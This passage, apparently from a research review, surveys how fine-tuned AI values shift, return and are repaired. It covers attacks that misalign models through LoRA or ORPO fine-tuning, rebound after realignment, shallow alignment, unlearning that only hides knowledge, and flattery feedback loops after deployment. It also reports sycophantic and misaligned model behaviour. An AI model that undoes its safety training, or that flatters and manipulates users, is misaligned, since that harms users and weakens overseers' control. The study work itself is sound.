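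The attacker's data consisted of 390 unsafe questions, each with an unsafe answer and a refusal. The researchers then asked the models 1,900 other unsafe questions, and three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe. The majority verdicts matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 200 answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GLM-4-9B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
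|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35 | 53 | 25 | 2 | 29 |
| LoRA | 74 | 78 | 75 | 9 | 59 |
| QLoRA | 68 | 76 | 64 | 11 | 55 |
| AdaLoRA | 76 | 73 | 49 | 2 | 50 |
| IA3 | 52 | 56 | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| DPO | 41 | 60 | 43 | 23 | 42 |
| ORPO | 76 | 77 | 69 | 80 | 75 |

ORPO was the most effective overall, mainly because it was the only one of the six methods that made Gemma broadly unsafe. LoRA needed the least data, and 13 examples were enough to make the other three models much less safe. Misalignment had little effect on ability. The average score on four benchmarks was 74.7 for the original models, 73.6 after ORPO and 75.7 after DPO. It fell to 68.5 after LoRA, partly because Llama more often failed to answer in the required format.

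The researchers tested realignment only on Llama and Gemma, using samples from two public safety datasets. DPO generally restored the most safety, except in models that LoRA or QLoRA had misaligned. It also reduced ability the most, clearly in Llama but only slightly in Gemma. When an attack had failed to misalign Gemma, realigning it anyway with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO increased its share of unsafe answers.

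Zhang and colleagues suggest that different methods work best for misalignment and realignment because their data differ. The attacker's examples pair specific harmful answers with standard refusals, so imitation works well. Realignment data contain varied pairs in which one answer is only safer than the other, and imitating the safer one may teach its wording more than the reason for preferring it. DPO instead trains the model on the comparison between the two answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the data and the method separately enough to confirm it.

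The researchers then put Llama-3.1-8B through five rounds of misalignment and realignment, using ORPO each time. Both gradually became less effective, with each misalignment producing fewer unsafe answers than the one before and each realignment leaving more. The model's ability also declined modestly. With a weaker safety dataset, the first realignment reduced unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%, and the rate then settled at about 77%, whether the model had last been misaligned or realigned.

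In another run, the defender used the attacker's own 390 examples with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This restored safety better than either public dataset, but over successive rounds, misalignment again produced fewer unsafe answers and realignment left more. The weights are not expected to return exactly to their earlier values. Swapping the answers does not reverse ORPO's gradient, because the model now imitates a different text, and even an exactly reversed step leaves the remainder derived above. But inexact reversal alone does not explain the trend, since a model could return to slightly different weights each time and still alternate between the same two levels of safety.

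Incomplete repair does not explain the pattern either. Suppose each stage moves the model 80% of the way towards the behaviour in its training data, on a scale where −1 is fully safe and +1 is fully unsafe. Starting from −1, the first misalignment takes the model to 0.60, the repair to −0.68, and the second misalignment to 0.66, so misalignment would become slightly stronger with repetition. For both misalignment and repair to weaken, later stages would have to move the model a smaller share of the way, which would mean the model had become harder to train.

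Differences in answer length, which distorted the repeated cycles in *An Emergent Mirage*, may also partly explain these results. The scores measure only the end of each stage, and a model can relearn a behaviour faster at first but still end up with less of it. The alternation covered one model and one training method, so it suggests a cumulative effect but does not establish a general result.

### Loss of plasticity as a possible cause

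A model that becomes harder to train may be losing plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. This differs from forgetting, which is the loss of something already learned. Dohare and colleagues showed in a 2024 *Nature* paper that neural networks can gradually lose plasticity during long training on changing data. In their experiments with simple images, smaller networks lost it sooner. Pollanen cites this work to explain the apparent hysteresis in DPO. If loss of plasticity affected value training, each successive repair by a developer would be less effective, and an attacker would have the same difficulty.

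Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in models trained on ordinary text. They trained each of eight models, with 5 million to 314 million weights not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn. Each language received 5 billion tokens, and the cycle repeated up to 48 times. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original.

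All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. Larger models first became better at learning Vietnamese, and the largest improved its score by more than 1.5% before it began to decline. The delay grew more slowly than model size, so the researchers expect that scale alone will postpone the problem but not prevent it. They reset the optimiser before each language, which rules out outdated running averages as the cause. The models also lost plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed constant. Changes such as growing weights and inactive units accompanied the decline, but the researchers did not identify a single cause.

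These results make it doubtful that a general loss of plasticity explains what happened to Llama after five rounds of alternation. The model with 83 million weights went through seven cycles of languages, each containing 40 billion tokens, before it declined. Llama is about 100 times larger and was trained on far less text. Zhang and colleagues used 390 examples for each misalignment and 950 for each realignment, with five passes over each set, which comes to 33,500 examples across all five rounds, counting repeats. However, repeated training towards opposite goals might reduce plasticity faster than learning one language after another, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test values or fine-tuning methods such as DPO.

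A control could help separate these explanations. One copy of Llama would train on harmless text for as many steps as the five rounds took, then be misaligned and realigned once. If both changes were as weak as in the fifth round, the amount of training would be the likely cause. If both were as strong as in the first, the cause would more likely be the repeated reversal of the model's values.

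## Why do suppressed behaviours return after little retraining?

Training can return a behaviour to its old frequency but leave the weights in a state from which the model can quickly relearn it. A model with two weights can show how this happens.

### A model with two weights

Let the model's output be

output = a × b

and let training reduce the squared error, ½(output − target)². The gradient on a is the error multiplied by b, and the gradient on b is the error multiplied by a. A small step of size h on both weights therefore changes the output by about

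h × (a² + b²) × (target − output)

a² + b² acts as a speed factor for learning. If a and b both start at 0.1, the output is 0.01 and the speed factor is 0.02. Training towards a target of 1 raises both weights together until each is 1. Suppose a developer then suppresses the behaviour by training only b until it falls to 0.01. The output is back to 0.01, but a is still 1. The speed factor is now about 1, so relearning starts about 50 times faster than the original learning did.

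The advantage shrinks as training goes on, because the original model's speed factor grows while it learns. With h = 0.01, the original needs about 340 steps to reach an output of 0.9, and the suppressed model needs about 150. The relearning savings are therefore about 190 steps, or 56%. Measuring only the first few steps would show a much larger effect than measuring the whole of relearning.

Savings are not inevitable. If the developer had trained both weights, they would have fallen together from 1 to 0.1, returning the model to its exact starting point. A residue remains because suppression did not reverse all the weight changes made during learning. Realignment with a new LoRA adapter resembles the case with savings, since the original weights stay frozen while the adapter changes the output.

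A large value of a would also speed up learning towards a target of −1. In this small model, the residue therefore speeds up learning in either direction and does not favour the old behaviour. A language model could have this kind of residue, one that favours a particular behaviour, or both.

### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that fine-tuned models tend to revert to the behaviour they acquired in pretraining. They distinguish resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, from rebound, a fine-tuned model's tendency to move back quickly when later training opposes the earlier fine-tuning.

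One theoretical argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next word a probability p, a compression program can store that word in about −log₂ p bits. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text. A model of limited size cannot compress everything equally well, and it saves the most space overall when it compresses the largest dataset best.

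Consider a large dataset for pretraining, a much smaller one for alignment, and a little new fine-tuning data. As the new data increase, the model compresses both of the older datasets less well. Ji and colleagues derive that, up to a constant factor,

loss of fit to alignment data = k × loss of fit to pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the softer spring further, and a small dataset behaves like a soft spring.

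The derivation assumes a particular mathematical form for how probability is spread over the answers in each dataset, which the researchers call their main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, so it includes only their sizes and leaves out the order of training, which can affect how much refusal a model loses later.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. However, the two directions use different answers, so the loss may be lower partly because earlier checkpoints write answers that are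 easier for any model to predict.

In the more informative rebound experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive film reviews followed by negative ones. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started the second stage with better scores, fell faster, and ended with worse scores than models trained on fewer. The decline later slowed in all the models, which the researchers think happened because the models were nearing their pretrained behaviour.

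A pull towards the pretrained state can explain why the better-trained model's score falls faster, but not why it ends up lower. If further change depended only on the current score, the better-trained model's score would not drop below the other model's. The better-trained model must therefore differ in a way the score does not capture, as the two-weight model does when a is still 1.

Rebound also increased with model size and the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones showed a faster first drop and a slower decline afterwards. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern as pretraining increased from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. If the trend continued, frontier models would lose fine-tuned values even more readily. But larger models may learn more from each negative example, which would also make the first drop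 faster. Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative test of the effect of size to later work.

### Two forces on the share of good answers

Fine-tuning on opposing data cannot separate a pull back to old behaviour from ordinary learning of the new data. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula that does separate them. Their alignment score S is the probability that the model's answer to a randomly chosen prompt meets some criterion, such as being safe. In the simplest case, each answer is a single token and learning one answer has no side effects on similar ones. Let G(i) be the probability of answer i among the model's good answers, B(i) its probability among the bad ones, and P(i) its frequency in the training data. After one small step of size h,

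change in S = h × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = sum of P(i) × [G(i) − B(i)]

rebound force = −S × (sum of G(i)²) + (1 − S) × (sum of B(i)²)

The driving force is positive when the training data resemble the model's own good answers more than its bad ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current behaviour. It usually lowers S when S is high and raises it when S is low, so strongly misaligned models are as unstable as strongly aligned ones.

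The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's answers are. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, and its bad answers are spread evenly over 20 possibilities. If it always refuses in the same words, the sum of G(i)² is 1 and the rebound force is

−0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.895

If it uses ten refusals equally often, the sum is 0.1 and the force is only −0.085. If both models are then trained on text that contains none of these answers, the driving force is zero, and each training step lowers the score of every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it. The score of the single refusal, given 90% of the time, therefore falls much more than the score of each of the ten refusals, given 9% of the time. As a result, the model with one refusal loses safety about ten times as fast.

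The formula has no term for the pretrained model. If the spread of answers stayed fixed, the rebound force alone would make S settle at about 5% in the first case and 33% in the second, whatever the score was before fine-tuning. This "rebound" therefore differs from the one Ji and colleagues describe, which pulls the model towards its pretrained behaviour. In both accounts, fine-tuned behaviour fades when later data do not support it.

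The formula also implies that S does not change, on average, when a model trains on a large random sample of its own answers with no grader or filter. P(i) then equals the model's own answer frequencies, so the driving force exactly cancels the rebound force. A cue, grader or filter breaks this balance, and S drifts in a direction that depends on which answers the procedure favours. The cancellation holds for one small step, but sampling errors could still accumulate over many rounds.

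For real text, Huang and colleagues add up the forces over every position in an answer. They also include a term for how much the model's predictions elsewhere change when it learns one piece of text. They assume that the relative pattern of these influences stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

### Why the first few words matter most

In an answer of many words, the factor S × (1 − S) also applies at each position, where S is the chance that the finished answer will be acceptable, given the words so far. Before the first word of a reply to a harmful request, S might be 50%, which makes the factor 0.25. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", S might be 99%, which makes the factor about 0.01. The same adjustment to the model's preferences then has about 25 times as much effect on safety at the start of the answer as it does after those words.

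This fits what researchers call shallow alignment. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer. Its probabilities for later tokens change much less, so an answer that begins by complying tends to continue that way. Bach and colleagues' test with prescribed opening words is consistent with this, because even the original Llama-3.1 often gave harmful answers after an opening that was not a refusal.

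Shallow alignment helps explain why suppressed behaviours return quickly. Safety training never removed the model's ability to give harmful answers, so later training only has to shift the probabilities of a few response openings. This explanation works best for refusals, where the opening settles whether the model complies. By contrast, a bank's model might discuss a customer's budget for several sentences before it recommends a loan or advises against one, so a shift in its advice need not be concentrated at the start of the response.

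### Tests of rebound and narrow data

Huang and colleagues tested their account on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They started with the base versions and first trained them briefly to follow instructions. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because even its base version showed signs of safety training. Unlike many realignment studies, these experiments trained all the weights.

Models in one experiment learned safe answers and then unsafe ones, while those in another learned harmful advice and then correct advice. In both experiments, the score quickly returned to its starting level, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. A few training steps on correct advice removed most of the emergent misalignment, much as a few hundred examples did in GPT-4o.

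Because the second stage in these runs used opposing data, the driving force alone could have caused the return. A further experiment addressed this by varying how narrow the first stage was. All four versions used the same harmful prompts:

- one fixed refusal for every prompt;
- ten stock refusals, chosen at random;
- safe answers written by Qwen3-8B;
- the same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical.

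Models trained on more varied answers became safer in the first stage. In the second stage, the models trained on narrower data lost safety faster, even when compared from equal safety scores. This also happened when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, where the driving force should be small. That result is the best evidence for the rebound force, because nothing in the new data contradicted the safe answers.

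The responses in the four datasets also differ in length, since a stock refusal is one short sentence and Qwen's safe answers are presumably longer. Length produced a false impression of lasting protection in *An Emergent Mirage*, so it could have affected this experiment too. Comparing one fixed refusal with ten stock refusals of similar length largely avoids the problem.

Developers can apply this finding by training wanted behaviour with varied examples. If self-training makes a model's answers more uniform with each round, then on this account later training would displace the model's values more easily, whether they are good or bad.

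### Equal scores, unequal speed

Two models can have the same alignment score but give individual answers at different rates. Suppose a model gives acceptable advice about savings 90% of the time, recommends a risky fund 9% of the time, and recommends an expensive loan 1% of the time. Self-training then makes the loan recommendation more common. Realignment brings the bad answers back to 10% in total, but the model now recommends the loan 8% of the time and the fund 2% of the time.

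A test that counts bad answers would score the repaired model and the original equally. But loan recommendations make up a tenth of the original's bad answers and four-fifths of the repaired model's. If both models now train on loan recommendations, the driving force is therefore −0.1 in the original and −0.8 in the repaired model. With the rebound force included, acceptable advice declines about 2.5 times as fast in the repaired model. This residue favours one behaviour, unlike the large weight in the two-weight model, which speeds up learning in either direction.

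Huang and colleagues looked for such an effect with three stages of training. The first stage taught a behaviour and the second trained the model the opposite way. The researchers then chose the second-stage checkpoint whose score was closest to the model's score before the first stage. For safety and sentiment, the two scores differed by less than half a percentage point. For emergent misalignment, which they measured on only 44 prompts, they allowed a difference of up to three points. The third stage started from these checkpoints and taught the first-stage behaviour again.

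Models with a longer first stage learned faster in the third stage, whether they were trained on safe answers, misaligned advice, or positive or negative film reviews. The researchers call this the rehearsal priming effect. They show the learning curves but don't quantify how much training the earlier exposure saved. In the emergent misalignment runs, a few steps of training on harmful advice restored the full misalignment after it had apparently disappeared.

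They also measured the probability that the matched Gemma models assigned to the text from the first stage. The table shows their results converted to a typical probability per token, averaged over three runs.

| Text from the first stage | Before the first stage | 128 steps, then reversed | 1,024 steps, then reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 25.2% | 31.7% | 35.2% |
| Misaligned advice | 9.8% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
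| Positive reviews | 5.0% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| Negative reviews | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.5% |

Although the models' behaviour scores returned to their original levels, none of the models returned to the original probability. Huang and colleagues interpret this as an imprint of the first stage, and point out that a pull towards pretraining cannot explain why the imprint grows with the length of the first stage.

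Part of the difference probably has another cause. A model trained on positive reviews and then on negative ones learns how film reviews are written during both stages, and this alone would make positive reviews more probable. Comparing it with a model trained only on the second stage would show how much of the increase comes from the first. The extra probability from lengthening the first stage is better evidence of an imprint. This effect is clear for safe answers but very small for reviews, and for misaligned advice the values rose and fell between 128 and 1,024 steps.

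The faster relearning needs a similar control. Models with a longer first stage also had more training in total, and the two-weight model shows that training can speed up learning in every direction. Giving some models an equally long first stage on unrelated text would show whether the speed-up was specific to the old behaviour. The experiment did not include this comparison.

The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, so it does not yet apply to DPO or reinforcement learning, which many self-training procedures use. The largest models tested had about 8 billion weights, and the researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of that size. They describe their results as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it.

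An imprint of this kind may also fade, as the savings in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* did after long fine-tuning. Zhang, Li and colleagues saw a weakening over five rounds of misalignment and realignment, but they measured only the results at the end of each stage, so their finding does not contradict rehearsal priming.

### Evidence from unlearning

Unlearning researchers have measured quick returns many more times, because they routinely check whether removed knowledge comes back. Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on small amounts of harmless, loosely related text could revive knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. They called this benign relearning, and it suggested that the unlearning methods of the time hid knowledge more than they erased it.

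Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, examined how the outcome depends on the strength of the unlearning. In one series, they gave the open model Yi-6B 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Methods included gradient ascent and training on random labels. They then briefly retrained the model on the text it was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on that text and on text it was meant to keep, before unlearning, after unlearning, and after retraining.

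| Method and learning rate | Text to forget | Text to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, lower rate | 78.9 → 0.1 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 0.4 → 65.3 |
| Gradient ascent, lower rate | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Random labels, six times higher | 78.9 → 0.0 → 4.3 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 2.8 |
| Gradient ascent, six times higher | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |

After unlearning with random labels, the model scored almost zero at both learning rates. It recovered completely after unlearning at the lower rate but hardly at all after unlearning at the higher rate. The score after unlearning therefore did not predict whether the knowledge would return.

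After retraining on the text to forget, the model's accuracy on the text to keep rose from 0.4% to 65.3%. The retraining did not include the text to keep, so this recovery suggests that unlearning had blocked the model's abilities without destroying them. The recovery on the text to forget is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned some of that text afresh during retraining.

Xu and colleagues suggest that small changes to the weights can ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its internal processing intact, whereas large changes in many layers add up to lasting damage. Their measurements of how far the model's internal activity moved from the original, averaged over all layers, support this. With gradient ascent at the lower learning rate, the distance was 11.5 after unlearning and 1.4 after retraining. At the higher rate, it was 133 after unlearning and 105 after retraining,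 so most of the shift remained.

The cases in the table where forgetting lasted are of no practical use, because the model also lost what it was meant to keep. Xu and colleagues found it very hard to remove knowledge permanently without such damage. They came closest by changing only the weights with the most influence on the text to forget. Accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after retraining, while accuracy on the text to keep fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and then rose to 58.3%. This test was milder than the main experiments, because the retraining used only text that the model was meant to keep. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance.

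### A case where little came back

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report much more durable results. They wrote 100 questions, each with a specific name, date or place as its answer, about five little-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 rewordings of the question, both with and without other questions and answers placed before it. By this standard, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could answer 76% of the questions before unlearning.

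Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to these questions and to answer other questions as the original model would. Most of its advantage comes from how it measures the distance between the model's answer and the target. If the model gives the target word a probability q, the strength of the training signal is

2 × (1 − q) for the common measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence

q × (1 − q) × ln((1 + q) ÷ q) for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which JensUn uses

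At the start of training, the model is very unlikely to answer "No idea". When the probability q of that answer is 0.001, the training signal is about 2 with the common measure and about 0.007 with JensUn. The common measure therefore changes the model drastically in the first steps, before the part of the training that protects other knowledge has any effect. JensUn starts with small changes, so it can run for longer without ruining the model.

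Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, on unrelated data or on the same-topic questions that the models were meant to keep answering. The table shows the percentage of forgotten facts that the models could still produce.

| Method and length of unlearning | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 200 steps | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| Kullback–Leibler, 200 steps | 1 | 40 | 51 |
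| RMU, 200 steps | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GradDiff lowers the probability of unwanted answers while training the model on the answers it should keep, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on unwanted topics. Doubling JensUn from 200 to 400 steps did not visibly improve forgetting, but it reduced later recovery from 23% to 3%. The additional steps must therefore have changed something that the questions used to test forgetting could not detect.

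In a harder test, the researchers retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten answers from two of the five topics and asked about the other three. It recovered 5% of the answers on those three topics after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000 (3 and 9 of 60, assuming 20 questions per topic). The model's general answers scored about as well as the original model's on a conversational test, so the durability of the forgetting did not depend on severe damage to the model's general abilities.

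Not every suppressed behaviour therefore returns quickly. But this exception has limits, since recovery was still growing between 200 and 1,000 steps and the largest model in the study had 8 billion weights. On another benchmark, which asked models to forget everything about ten famous people, JensUn left 6% to 16% of the answers available even before any retraining. With 20 people, it left 17% to 20%.

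### From facts to values

A recovered fact is easier to recognise than a recovered value. If a model had stopped giving the year of an eruption and gives it again after retraining on questions about a witch trial, the retraining cannot have taught it the year, so the fact must have survived in the weights. A model retrained on pushy loan advice may also start to give pushy advice about insurance, but it could have learned this from the loan examples even if no trace of an earlier shift remained. To show that an old value has returned, researchers need to give the same training to a model that never had the shift and compare the two.

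Changing a value also erases less than removing a fact. A developer can, in principle, remove a date from a model. But a model that gives good financial advice must also contain a good deal of information about bad advice, if only to warn against it. Both kinds of answer remain possible, and training changes how often the model gives each. This is a reason to expect values to shift back at least as easily as facts return, and shallow alignment suggests the same for refusals.

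A recent value shift, however, may be less firmly learned than a fact. Models learn historical facts and computer code in pretraining, where these may appear many times and in many forms, while a few rounds of self-training add comparatively little data. If elasticity works as Ji and colleagues describe, a shift produced by so little data should fade first. Huang and colleagues restrict their account of unlearning to knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, because their assumptions do not hold for pretraining. The large recoveries in unlearning studies may therefore overstate how strongly a suppressed value shift would return.

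JensUn, the durable case, is the most promising method to carry over to realignment. It gives the model a definite answer to replace the old one, trains it for longer than the test scores seem to require, and includes several rewordings of each question in the training. Realignment could use all three, with the wanted advice in place of "No idea". But none of these studies tried JensUn on a value shift, let alone on one that arose through self-training.

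### A return in either direction

The same mechanisms make it easier to repair a model and to corrupt it later, whether deliberately or by accident. A model that behaved well before its values shifted can quickly relearn to do so, because the earlier training left traces. After the repair, the model retains traces of both good and bad behaviour, and the data it trains on next determine which behaviour is strengthened.

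In self-training, the repaired model generates the next round of training data, which passes through the developer's grader and filter. In the earlier example of slow drift, the model shifted by 0.5 percentage points a round, and the alarm sounded after four rounds. If the developer realigns the model but keeps a faulty grader, and the residue of the first shift makes the second 2.5 times as fast, the alarm will sound after two rounds. Tests that were frequent enough the first time could then be too infrequent. If the developer instead rolls back to a checkpoint from before the shift, there is no residue, and the alarm would again sound after four rounds with the same faulty grader.

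## What does deployment between training rounds change that no rollback undoes?

While a model with shifted values is in service, people talk to it, rate its answers, act on its advice and publish what it writes. A developer can restore the earlier weights, but the restored model then serves people who have spent weeks using the shifted one. Their ratings and conversations supply the data for the next round of training, which can reintroduce the values that the developer removed.

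### How a model changes the data it learns from

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, and its later data seem to confirm the rating.

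They write D(θ) for the data that result when an institution uses a model with weights θ. Retraining on the latest data then means

θ(t+1) = the weights with the lowest average error on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, including that small changes in the weights have only a limited effect on the data. A stable model can still have bad values. For example, a model that flatters its users is stable if they have come to want exactly as much flattery as it gives.

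In this theory, the same model always produces the same data, whatever the institution deployed before it. Rolling back the weights would therefore bring back the old population too. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, dropped this assumption and gave the population a memory:

population(t) = Tr(population(t−1), θ(t))

Tr is a fixed rule for how people in a given state respond to a model. Rollback resets θ(t), but population(t−1) is still the one that the shifted model left behind. In one of their examples, the new population is a mixture of the old one and the one that the current model would eventually produce:

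population(t) = (1 − δ) × population(t−1) + δ × D(θ(t))

A smaller δ means a longer memory. With δ = 1 there is no memory, and rollback restores the population at once, as in the original theory.

### An example with flattery

Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes how much flattery users want, and another describes how much the model gives them. Both start at 0.2. A bad round of self-training then raises the model's level to 0.8. With δ = 0.1, each round of deployment gives

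new taste = 0.9 × old taste + 0.1 × model level

Taste rises to 0.26 after one round and to about 0.45 after five, when the developer notices the problem. The table shows what happens next under four policies.

| Policy after round 5 | Taste 5 rounds later | Taste 15 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model at 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Roll back to 0.2 and hold the model there | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Roll back, then train each new model to match current taste | 0.45 | 0.45 |
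| Hold the model at 0 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Holding the restored model at 0.2 moves taste back toward its old level, but slowly. The gap shrinks by a tenth each round, so after five rounds of exposure, taste takes 31 rounds to come within 0.01 of that level.

If the developer goes back to training on users' preferences, the benefit of the rollback is gone after one round. The next model learns a level of 0.45, which is what users now want, and both the model's level and the users' preferred level stay there. This happens even if the graders are sound and the developer has deleted all the old data.

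Holding the model at 0 would bring taste back to 0.2 in about eight rounds. But the developer would be using the model to change what people want, and many users would find it cold in the meantime.

The example leaves out other influences on people's tastes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a version of the mixture rule with a data source that the model does not affect. For flattery, this could be friends, colleagues and books. If these pull taste towards 0.2 with a weight of 0.05, and the weight on old taste falls to 0.85, taste declines even when each model matches it. After five rounds it would be about 0.39, so the population would recover without intervention, but more slowly than if the developer held the model at 0.2.

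People may also respond at different speeds. In another example from Brown and colleagues, one group reacts to the current model, a second to the previous model, and so on. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) mentions loan applicants who need months to build a credit history after a bank changes its criteria. A developer who retrains right after a rollback would learn partly from people who are still responding to the shifted model. Brown and colleagues also analyse keeping one model in service until every group has caught up before retraining. In the example with delayed groups, this takes about as many rounds of deployment to settle as retraining after every round, but fewer training runs.

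These are mathematical results about simple prediction models. The δ of 0.1 is invented, and a round could last a week or a year. Experiments would be needed to show whether people's tastes follow a chatbot in this way.

### Ratings and chats from the shifted model

According to OpenAI, the user ratings used to train the April 2025 update probably increased its flattery, because ratings can favour more agreeable answers. Users presumably kept rating answers during the days the update was live. OpenAI did not report what it did with those ratings.

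A developer can discard such ratings within hours if it logged which version wrote each answer and has not yet trained on them. It also needs to discard chats with the shifted model, because the model influences what people ask. A user whom the model encouraged to quit a job may return with questions that treat the decision as settled, and a later model trained on those conversations learns to treat it as settled too.

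Ratings that people give after the rollback are harder to deal with. If the shifted model has changed people's taste, they will mark down the restored model's answers, and the developer can't filter out those ratings by date or model version because the log will show the right ones. The developer could use ratings only from people who never used the shifted model, or pay trained raters to apply written criteria. Either option takes weeks to arrange and excludes some of the product's most active users.

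OpenAI's account documents that user ratings can push a model towards flattery. It is plausible, but not established, that a few days of using a flattering model change how people rate the next one.

### Opinions and the lock-in hypothesis

Deployment may change users' opinions as well as their tastes. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, cite a series of experiments in which language models influenced what people thought, through conversation, search results or suggestions. In one of them (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023), writing with a biased assistant influenced people's opinions. Qiu and colleagues add that such influence need not be harmful or irreversible. How much of this influence remains after a rollback depends on how long the changed opinions last once people stop using the shifted model.

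A developer that knows who used the shifted model can notify those users within days and tell them which kinds of advice were slanted. But the users still have to correct their own opinions, and some will have forgotten where they got them.

Qiu and colleagues are concerned with a larger effect, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority and then learn them again. Their hypothesis is that this loop will eventually make whole populations settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown number. Each of them takes a new, imperfect measurement every round. The AI also learns from the users' beliefs, with weight λ₁, and the users learn from the AI's latest statement, with weight λ₂. The users treat that statement as independent evidence, although it partly repeats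 what they told the AI, so the group counts the same evidence again and again. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Otherwise it converges on the truth. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 cross the threshold. Above the threshold, confidence grows by a roughly constant percentage each round, about 10% if the product is 1.21. New measurements add only a constant amount, so they count for less and less.

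In these equations, if the developer rolls back only the AI's belief, the AI picks up the false belief again from users in the next round. If the AI also stops learning from users, the false belief disappears within two rounds. Recovery is this fast because each user's belief depends only on the user's own measurements and the AI's latest statement. Real people also remember what they thought last month, as users do in Brown and colleagues' version, and would probably recover more slowly.

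Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run on the small model GPT-4.1-Nano and holding differing opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Each round, the agents consulted an authority, which was the same model with access to all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement, but because one model played every part, the result may reflect that model's tendencies more than human behaviour.

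The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. On their main measure, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. It also turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, version changes were associated with lower variety on all six measures, though only two results were statistically significant.

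Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The evidence is also indirect, because they did not establish that the new versions had learned from these users, and people can type about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. The claim that a whole population could be locked in therefore still rests on an argument supported by a model and a simulation.

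### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a model can be strong enough to make a developer reverse a decision. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The blogger Willison (2025) noted that users got no notice and lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. On 8 August, after many complaints, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On 12 August he announced its return for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) confirms the sequence.

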